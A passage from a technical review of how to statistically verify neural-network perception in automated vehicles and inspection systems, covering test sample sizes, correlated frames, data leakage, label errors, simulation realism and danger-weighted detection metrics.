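| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

Yang and Wang (2026), in *SafeRestore*, use such a calculation in semiconductor inspection. Their software sharpens or otherwise restores a microscope image before a defect detector examines it, and sends doubtful images to a person. They wanted the detector to lose most of a defect in no more than 15% of the images that the software passes on. With one trained version, this happened in 14 of 158 images (8.9%). That version met the requirement because the upper limit on its true rate was 13.5%. With another, it happened in 20 of 169 (11.8%), and that version failed because its upper limit was 16.7%. A second dataset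 had only 13 defect images for the check, too few to support a 15% limit even with no errors.

A zero-failure test also rejects many good components. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, gets through 2,995 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for tests that allow some failures. A test that passes this component 95% of the time, and a component at the limit only 5% of the time, needs about 31,500 trials.

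Before testing starts, the team has to decide how many errors it will allow. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials with no errors allowed, sees one error and extends the test to 4,740 trials. A component whose error rate is exactly at the limit now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions raise it more. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind, although sequential tests, which have stricter stopping rules, do allow it. Yang and Wang point out that picking whichever of five versions passes could similarly raise a 10% risk of a wrong pass to as much as 50%.

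### Frames are not independent trials

These numbers apply only to independent trials. Images from one video are not independent, because errors tend to repeat from one image to the next, as with the crouching worker described earlier. Suppose a team films 30 people for five seconds each at 20 images a second, and the system makes no errors. If each person counts as one trial, the result supports a limit of 9.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent images would support.

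An independent unit is a piece of test data, such as a separate recording, whose result is not tied to that of another piece. The 3,000 images usually contain more information than 30 units and much less than 3,000. A common approximation from survey statistics is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of images, *m* the number per recording and ρ the correlation between errors in the same recording. With 100 images per recording, the 3,000 images are worth about 275 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 59 if it is 0.5. A team seldom knows ρ before the test, so counting recordings is the safer choice.

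### Near-copies in training and test data

Neighbouring images cause a different problem when a team splits its data at random. If 80% of a video's images go into training, 96% of the test images have an immediate neighbour in the training data, so a network can score well on the test by memorising the scene.

*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) used drone videos of city streets to compare a detector's score on validation data, which developers use to estimate performance, with its score on separate test data. The second method of splitting the data kept each video together, along with any other images that looked very similar.

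| Images | Division | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone videos | Random | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| Drone videos | By group | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Wheat fields | Random | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Wheat fields | By group | 70.0 | 62.5 |

The two drone detectors were about equally good, but dividing the data at random made one look much better. For wheat, the estimate was still 7.5 points too high after grouping. The test images came from Asian regions that were absent from the rest of the data, and removing near-copies doesn't correct for that.

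Separate recordings can also show the same street. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined networks that map the road from sensor data. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, over 80% of the validation and test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample. Some methods lost more than 45 points when training and test data came from different places.

*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes a simple check in which engineers deliberately leak some images between the training and test sets and measure the scores again. The scores rise noticeably if the original split was clean, but hardly change if the two sets already shared near-copies.

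### Does a limit met in clear weather hold in rain?

A test supports a limit only for data like the test data, even if the test is large and its units are independent. Yang and Wang set their software's thresholds on three classes of defect. When they applied the software to three other classes, the detector missed most of the defect in 81% to 90% of the images that the software passed on, above the 15% limit.

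In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung propose a way to test whether a performance target transfers from one condition to another. They tried it on a detector that finds cars in lidar data using four separately trained neural networks. The detector reports a car only if at least three networks mark one in the same place. Patel and Jung calculate two kinds of uncertainty for each detection. "Spatial" uncertainty grows as the networks disagree more about the car's position and size, and "existence" uncertainty grows as their average confidence falls. Software rejects any detection above an uncertainty threshold before it reaches the planning software.

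The performance target limits wrong detections. In each frame (one lidar scan), the researchers calculate what share of the accepted detections match no labelled car closely enough. The average of this share over all frames has to stay below the limit. The test has three steps:

1. **Choose a threshold in one condition, such as near distance.** The team tries thresholds from the strictest upwards and keeps the last one that passes a statistical test before the first failure. If the units are independent, this threshold meets the limit with 95% confidence, but only for near cars.
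2. **Use it unchanged in another condition, such as far distance.** From separate recordings, the team calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections.
3. **Compare the interval with the limit.** The target is *applicable* if the whole interval is at or below the limit, *not applicable* if the whole interval is above it, and *not determined* otherwise.

With a limit of 10%, for example, an interval from 4% to 8% means applicable, 13% to 19% means not applicable, and 7% to 14% means not determined. A result of not determined does not count as a pass, so the team has to collect more data and treat the condition as unverified until then.

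Patel and Jung tested changes in both directions between near and far distances, clear and rainy weather, and the nuScenes and KITTI datasets. Each dataset had its own trained detector, so switching datasets changed the sensor, location and networks at once. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance and added 5% and 10% for exploration.

### Counting frames and counting recordings

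They analysed the data twice, once with each frame as an independent unit and once with each recording.

| | Counted by frame | Counted by recording |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that were applicable or not applicable | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Transfers found not applicable | Several | None |
| Lowest of the limits that nuScenes had enough units to support | 1% | 10%, and none in rain |
| Lowest of the limits that KITTI had enough units to support | 1% | None |

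In the count by frame, only the spatial threshold transferred from nuScenes to KITTI consistently missed the 1% target. Some thresholds also missed it when the distance changed, depending on how the researchers had split the data. At the 10% target, thresholds chosen at near distance usually failed at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather usually failed in rain, for at least one of the two kinds of uncertainty. Thresholds transferred from far to near distance, or from rain to clear weather, met the target.

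When each recording counts as one unit, neither dataset had enough units for any of the three target limits. For the 1% limit, the team needs 299 error-free recordings to choose a threshold and 368 to test it. The second number is larger because the interval has two ends, and each gets half of the 5% error. The nuScenes validation data contain 150 recordings of about 20 seconds, of which 24 show rain in daylight. A team would need at least 667 rain recordings, almost 28 times the 24 available. Even 150 may be too high a count, because some of the recordings come from the same drive and share its weather.

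Patel and Jung treat the recording as the correct unit unless someone shows that the frames are independent. That seems right, and it means their study does not prove that the target fails in rain. The failures counted by frame are still a useful warning. They appeared again when the researchers kept each recording in one part of the data, so near-copies shared between the parts do not explain them.

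### The price of rejecting detections

A detector can meet a limit on wrong detections by rejecting nearly everything. With the limit at 1%, the transferred thresholds that met it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. When the spatial threshold was transferred from KITTI to nuScenes, almost no frames had any accepted detections left. A frame without detections counts as having no wrong ones, so the detector met the limit by reporting almost no cars.

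The 29% is a share of the cars that the four networks had already found. On nuScenes, their detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold was applied, so keeping 29% of those would leave the planning software with about 12% of the cars. Patel and Jung therefore report, with every pass, the share of correct detections kept. They also call for a second performance target, for missed objects, because a miss can be more dangerous than a false alarm.

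### Why a common score missed the change in rain

Developers often summarise how well an uncertainty measure works with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Counted by frame, a threshold failed the 10% limit in each of these transfers:

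| Transfer | Wrong share of all detections | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly, but the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames, went from 9% to 17%. AUROC compares wrong detections with correct ones, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 17% of wrong ones in any weather. In clear weather, 67 of every 100 detections are correct, so the threshold accepts about 40 correct and 6 wrong detections, and 12% of those accepted are wrong. In rain, only 58 of every 100 are correct, so it accepts about 35 correct and 7 wrong, and the share rises to 17%. The wrong detections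 in rain were also spread differently over the frames, which increased the per-frame average further. The rain recordings came from different places with different traffic, so rain itself may not be the cause.

The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed for another reason. Spatial uncertainty was generally lower on KITTI, so the nuScenes threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. A new threshold would compensate for this shift. If a target is not met in rain, the manufacturer can use a separate threshold for rain, but the car then needs a reliable way to detect it. Otherwise the manufacturer can choose one stricter threshold for all weather, restrict the operational design domain, or add a safeguard elsewhere in the car.

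### Limits too low to test directly

In the freight-train example, the limit was one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Supporting that limit takes 30 million hours without a failure, or more than eight years for 1,000 trains running ten hours a day. A change to the neural network could restart the count. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the test driving needed for road vehicles and found none that could fully replace it.

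Redundancy appears to reduce the number of test trials the most. If two independent sensors each miss at most 1% of objects, both miss the same object at most 0.01% of the time. A team can support the 1% limits with 368 error-free trials of each sensor, whereas testing the 0.01% limit directly would take 29,956 error-free trials of the pair. As with the redundant rail channels, this works only if the misses are independent. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which of 187,544 objects in nuScenes a camera detector and a lidar detector found. The fourth column below shows the product of the two detectors' miss rates, calculated from these results.

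| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

These are research detectors, and a badly placed box counts as a miss. Still, at every distance, both sensors missed the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent. Some faults also affect the combined data after it leaves the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* cites calibration faults, which shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. Counting joint misses directly would remove the need to assume independence, but it would again require the 29,956 trials.

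Vehicles already in service supply far more data than any test fleet. Waymo (2026) compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. By June 2026, the cars had driven about 271 million miles, and Waymo reported 55 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about 3 such crashes for the cars and 58 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the cars' rate is at most about one in 35 million miles, compared with one in 4.7 million for human drivers.

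This is strong evidence about the whole car on the roads where it drives, which Quartz (2026) describes as exclusively pre-mapped urban roads. It doesn't give the perception component's miss rate, since many misses cause no crash. It is also available only after release, and the software may have changed while the miles were being driven. For rarer events, even this mileage is too small. If no events occurred in 271 million miles, the data would support an upper limit of one event per 91 million miles.

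Engineers can also use experience with earlier vehicles as a "prior", a starting estimate that they update with new test results. The choice of prior strongly affects how many trials are needed. If no errors occur, a flat prior requires about 3/*r* trials, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, requires only about 1.9/*r*, although neither contains any information about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including earlier experience. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes a cautious alternative that considers every prior compatible with the available evidence and reports the least favourable result.

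Simulation can supply any number of trials, and Wiesbrock recommends it for reaching the required numbers. A million simulated encounters without a miss support an upper limit of three misses per million, but only inside the simulator. If one real encounter in 1,000 contains something the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as an unusual reflection, the real miss rate could be 0.1%. To show that such encounters are rarer than one in 1,000, a team would have to examine 2,995 independent real encounters and find nothing in them that the simulator fails to reproduce.

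Replaying recorded sensor data through new software avoids this problem, because the data are real. Betschinske and colleagues note that a new sensor or mounting position can make the old recordings unsuitable. A team that has used the recordings to find and fix errors also needs new recordings for the final count.

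## How is the quality of a test dataset checked?

Every error count described so far relies on labels. When a detector and a label disagree, testers record an error by the detector, so wrong labels give wrong results however many recordings a team has. A dataset may also lack whole groups of people, or contain simulated scenes that differ from real ones in ways that affect a network's output. Some safety engineers therefore treat a dataset as a product that can be defective.

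### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 organises work on a dataset as a life cycle, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The examples in the table are invented and concern a person changing a tyre on the hard shoulder at night.

| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives the necessary content from safety requirements and the operational design domain | The data must show people crouching beside stopped cars at night |
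| Design | Chooses sources, labels and extra information to record | Staged scenes with a dummy, with posture and lighting noted |
| Implementation | Collects, generates and labels the data | A crew records the scenes and labellers outline each figure |
| Verification | Checks the data against the written requirements | Software counts the crouching figures |
| Validation | Checks that the data suit their intended use | Engineers compare the staged scenes with real breakdowns |
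| Maintenance | Updates the data as conditions change | The crew records a new type of warning light |

In each of the first three stages, the team also does a safety analysis, looking for gaps that could make the component unsafe and adding requirements to close them. Without this analysis, a dataset with no crouching people could pass verification because nobody had thought to require them.

The standard also names properties from which teams can derive requirements, including completeness (coverage), independence (no leakage from training data) and traceability. In their paper on hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues describe traceability as a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements. A team that deletes some recordings can then see which safety claim has lost its evidence.

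### From a requirement to a check

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues illustrate the process with semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a class:

1. **Write the requirement.** The training and development data must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully labelled.
2. **Review it.** Reviewers check that it is unambiguous, that it traces back to a safety requirement, and that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain.
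3. **Test groups of similar cases.** A dataset of 11,000 labelled images passes and one of 9,000 fails. One with 11,000 images but only 9,500 labelled also fails, which reveals that 1,500 images missed the labelling step.
4. **Test the boundaries.** A second requirement says that pedestrians in the data may be at most 70% hidden. A pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails.
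5. **Guess likely errors.** Engineers know that detectors mistake shadows for obstacles, so they add simulated scenes with such shadows to the test data.

The numbers are illustrative, and the case includes no results from a real detector. It shows how to make a requirement checkable, but a checkable requirement can still be poor. For example, a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would satisfy the 70% rule. It would be more useful to require a minimum number of people who are 50% to 70% hidden. A separate set should cover people who are more than 70% hidden, because a vehicle should slow down even when only a child's head is visible above a car bonnet.

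The number of images is also weak evidence of a dataset's quality. The case separately requires at least 2,200 real-world test images, but a camera taking 20 images a second could record that many in under two minutes. The review in the second step therefore matters most, and the case gives no calculation for it.

### Data hazard analysis

*Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes a way to find missing requirements. Its data hazard analysis adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers take each part of a system, ask how it could fail and trace the effects upwards through the system. In the adapted version, the parts are the attributes, samples and sources of a dataset. The researchers work on certifying aircraft software, so the invented row below analyses the attribute "person lying down" for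 an uncrewed helicopter that uses a camera to check that nobody is on its landing site.

| | If the attribute is absent | If the attribute is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in the data | No image shows a person lying down | Labellers marked people on stretchers as baggage |
| Effect on the component | It may miss a casualty on the ground | It learns to report casualties as baggage |
| Effect on the test | The miss rate looks good because the test has no such people | Correct reports count as false alarms |
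| Effect on the helicopter | It treats the site as clear and descends | It treats the site as free of people and descends |
| Possible harm | Death of the casualty | Death of the casualty |
| Action | Stage recordings with dummies; until then, require someone on the ground to confirm that the site is clear | Have a second person check every label for baggage |

The team does this before choosing its data sources, so that it collects the attributes with the worst consequences first. If a gap remains, the team can generate synthetic data or add a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and it has to tell the certification authority what is still missing. Carter and colleagues illustrate the method with entries from the CV-HAZOP checklist, and suggest adding the expected effect on the model and, where data exist, a probability. They do not report a trial of the method.

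### Failure analysis of the learning process

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) applies the same kind of analysis to model building. It divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from vehicles in service, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. For example, the data may show the wrong season if a collection request takes too long, and the test result gives false confidence if the final test data derive from the training data.

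The process analysis complements data hazard analysis. In the landing-site example, data hazard analysis identifies which people are missing from the data. The process analysis would record only "incomplete data requested", but it might explain how the gap arose. One of its remedies is to involve people who know the operation, such as a medic, who would have mentioned stretchers.

Teams rank the failures by a risk priority number, the product of ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A team that works down this ranking may deal with a nuisance before a potentially fatal failure. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, a potentially fatal failure rated 10 × 2 × 3 scores 60, while a nuisance rated 4 × 5 × 4 scores 80.

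Some of the suggested remedies also don't match the failures they are meant to address. The template's remedy for inadequate feature engineering (poor preparation of the inputs) is to document the transformations, which helps someone find the mistake later but does not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, leave demonstrating the method's benefits to future work.

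### How many labels are wrong?

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four widely used datasets. Some annotators marked every object they could see, others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. The table compares the number of label errors with the number of original labels. The last two columns count only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the annotators largely agreed on.

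| Dataset | Missing, all sizes | Missing, larger and clear | Badly placed, larger and clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (streets) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% |

The figure for KITTI is large partly because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Most of the missing objects are small. But even the strict 2.4% is 120 times the earlier example limit of one miss in 5,000 encounters, so nobody could check that limit with labels of this quality.

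The new labels changed detectors' scores considerably. On KITTI, RT-DETR's average precision fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first among the six detectors, although Penquitt and colleagues found rankings largely stable overall. It had probably been finding real objects that the old labels omitted, and those detections had counted as false alarms.

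These scores measure accuracy, and many of the added objects are too distant to matter for braking. The greater danger is that labellers and detectors overlook the same people. Suppose a test contains 1,000 people and the detector misses 20, or 2%. If labellers overlooked 50 people, including 15 of those 20, the test records only 5 misses among 950 labelled people, or about 0.5%, roughly a quarter of the true rate. It also counts 35 correct detections as false alarms because those people were not labelled.

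Software can help to find such errors, but not reliably. Penquitt and colleagues got the best results from the simplest method they tested, reviewing the detections that match no label, starting with those of highest confidence. On KITTI, at the best setting, this method found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were genuine. Three purpose-built methods did worse on all four datasets. Reviewing every unmatched detection found almost all the errors, but a person had to look at about 56 suggestions for each genuine one.

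Careful human labelling works better and takes less time than one might expect. For pedestrians in KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports about 104 seconds of work to draw each box and another 125 to verify it. At that rate, drawing and verifying boxes for the 15,000 people needed to support a limit of one miss in 5,000 would take about 950 hours, compared with the 150,000 hours of driving in the false-alarm example. When experts reviewed a sample of KITTI images, they found that the new labels still omitted 11.6% of all visible objects, down from 41.5% in the original labels.

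### Are simulated images a fair substitute?

A simulator supplies perfect labels because it places every object, but its images may be unrealistic. The most direct way to check their realism is to rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator, with the same positions, lighting and camera settings, and run the same detector on both versions.

A detector should miss mostly the same people in the real and simulated images, not just the same number. Suppose it misses 100 of the same 1,000 people in each set. If most of the missed people are the same, the simulator reproduces what makes a person hard to detect. If only 10 are the same, the overlap is no more than chance would produce, and engineers who studied the simulated misses would be fixing the wrong problems. A team should also check that a change in conditions has the same effect in both sets. If a wet road adds three percentage points to the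 real miss rate, it should add about three in the simulator.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* concluded in 2021 that real-world tests remain crucial, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Later work often doesn't compare synthetic data with real data. Abbaspour and colleagues treat their simulated shadows as objective evidence of safety without checking them against real ones. Their method also calls for real recordings of misleading shadows, which would make the check possible. Pasandideh and Rettberg's redrawn images of a robot's track have a similar weakness.

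*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) presents a better way to predict how well a model drives, tested first in a simulator and then on a real remote-controlled car with a camera. The improvement in prediction was even larger on the car. This supports the scoring method, but it doesn't show that simulated images can replace real ones in a test of a detector.

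### Weighting errors by danger

Even with perfect labels, an average can mislead. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, give the example of a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common scores count this miss the same as one directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues point out that this makes the detector look worse than it is, but the opposite can happen too. In this invented test, 100 of 1,000 people are 1.5 seconds from being hit:

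| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 900 people in no immediate danger | 30 | 15 |
| Misses among the 100 people in danger | 0 | 10 |
| Average miss rate | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Miss rate if each person in danger counts 20 times | 1.0% | 7.4% |

Detector B has the better average but is far more dangerous. The weighted rate is the total weight of the missed people divided by the total weight of all people. The factor of 20 is a judgement, so a team should also report the results for the two groups separately.

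Distance is the simplest basis for a weight. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use it to judge how well a predicted box *P* fits the true box *G*. The usual measure is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Their version, EC-IoU, is

EC-IoU = *W*(*P* ∩ *G*) / (*W*(*G*) + *A*(*P*) − *A*(*P* ∩ *G*)),

where *A* is ordinary area and *W* is area with extra weight near the sensor-carrying car. The weight at each point is (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α, and a larger α increases the emphasis on the near side.

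Suppose another car extends from 8 to 12 metres ahead, and a detector places it one metre too near or one metre too far. The usual measure is 0.6 in both cases. With α = 2, and ignoring the car's width, EC-IoU is 0.66 when the box is too near and 0.54 when it is too far. Placing the car too far away is more dangerous because the planning software then overestimates the available stopping distance by a metre.

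This can change which system looks best. At an intersection near Munich, lidar detection that combined a car's sensor with a roadside one scored 67.5, compared with 57.0 for the car's sensor alone. When Liao and colleagues matched boxes by EC-IoU, the scores fell to 55.8 and 55.1. The roadside sensor still helped, but the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car.

Distance alone does not account for speed. A car 15 metres ahead of a vehicle and moving at the same speed is no immediate threat to it, but an oncoming car 60 metres away with a closing speed of 30 metres per second is two seconds from impact. Time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, ranks these correctly, and Liao and colleagues name it as a possible addition. Other scores cover more factors. The one in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*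 (2025) includes how long detection takes, and the one in *EPSM* (2025) accounts for how severe a collision would be and for errors in lane detection. Both papers caution that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

There is some evidence on this question for danger-weighted scores, almost all from simulators and recorded data. In an earlier study, Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with how often a simulated car crashed. A correlation of 1 would mean the score predicted the crash rate perfectly.

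| Score | Strength of correlation with the simulated crash rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.806 |
| The same score combined with their safety measure | 0.925 |

The safety measure gives higher scores to boxes that cover the whole object and are no farther away than the object. The combined score accounts for about 86% of the variation in crash rates, compared with 49% for mean average precision. This is the strongest evidence for any of the checks in this section, though the researchers were testing their own measure.

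They also used EC-IoU to train a driving model that turns sensor data into a planned path. On the recorded nuScenes data, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the standard detection score also dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team that selected models by the standard score would therefore have rejected the one with fewer collisions.

Liao and colleagues estimate that roadside sensors could cut crashes at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They assume that crashes fall linearly as the detection score rises, but under that assumption, doubling the improvement in the score would give a negative number of crashes. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and the estimate should not count as evidence of a safety benefit.

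Aich and colleagues compared driving models' errors on recorded data with how the models drove in a simulator, and found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had. Small errors can build up once a model's own steering determines what it sees next. Giving more weight to situations in which the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%. An earlier attempt to weight errors by the car's speed had not helped, even though errors at high speed are more dangerous, so a weighting that seems sensible still needs to be tested against actual driving.

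No comparable evidence supports the other checks. The ISO/PAS 8800 case, data hazard analysis and the analysis of the learning process are proposals without results from vehicles in operation. Penquitt and colleagues measured how better labels change scores but did not measure their effect on crash rates. Correct labels are still worth paying for, because errors in the labels carry over into any score, weighted or not.
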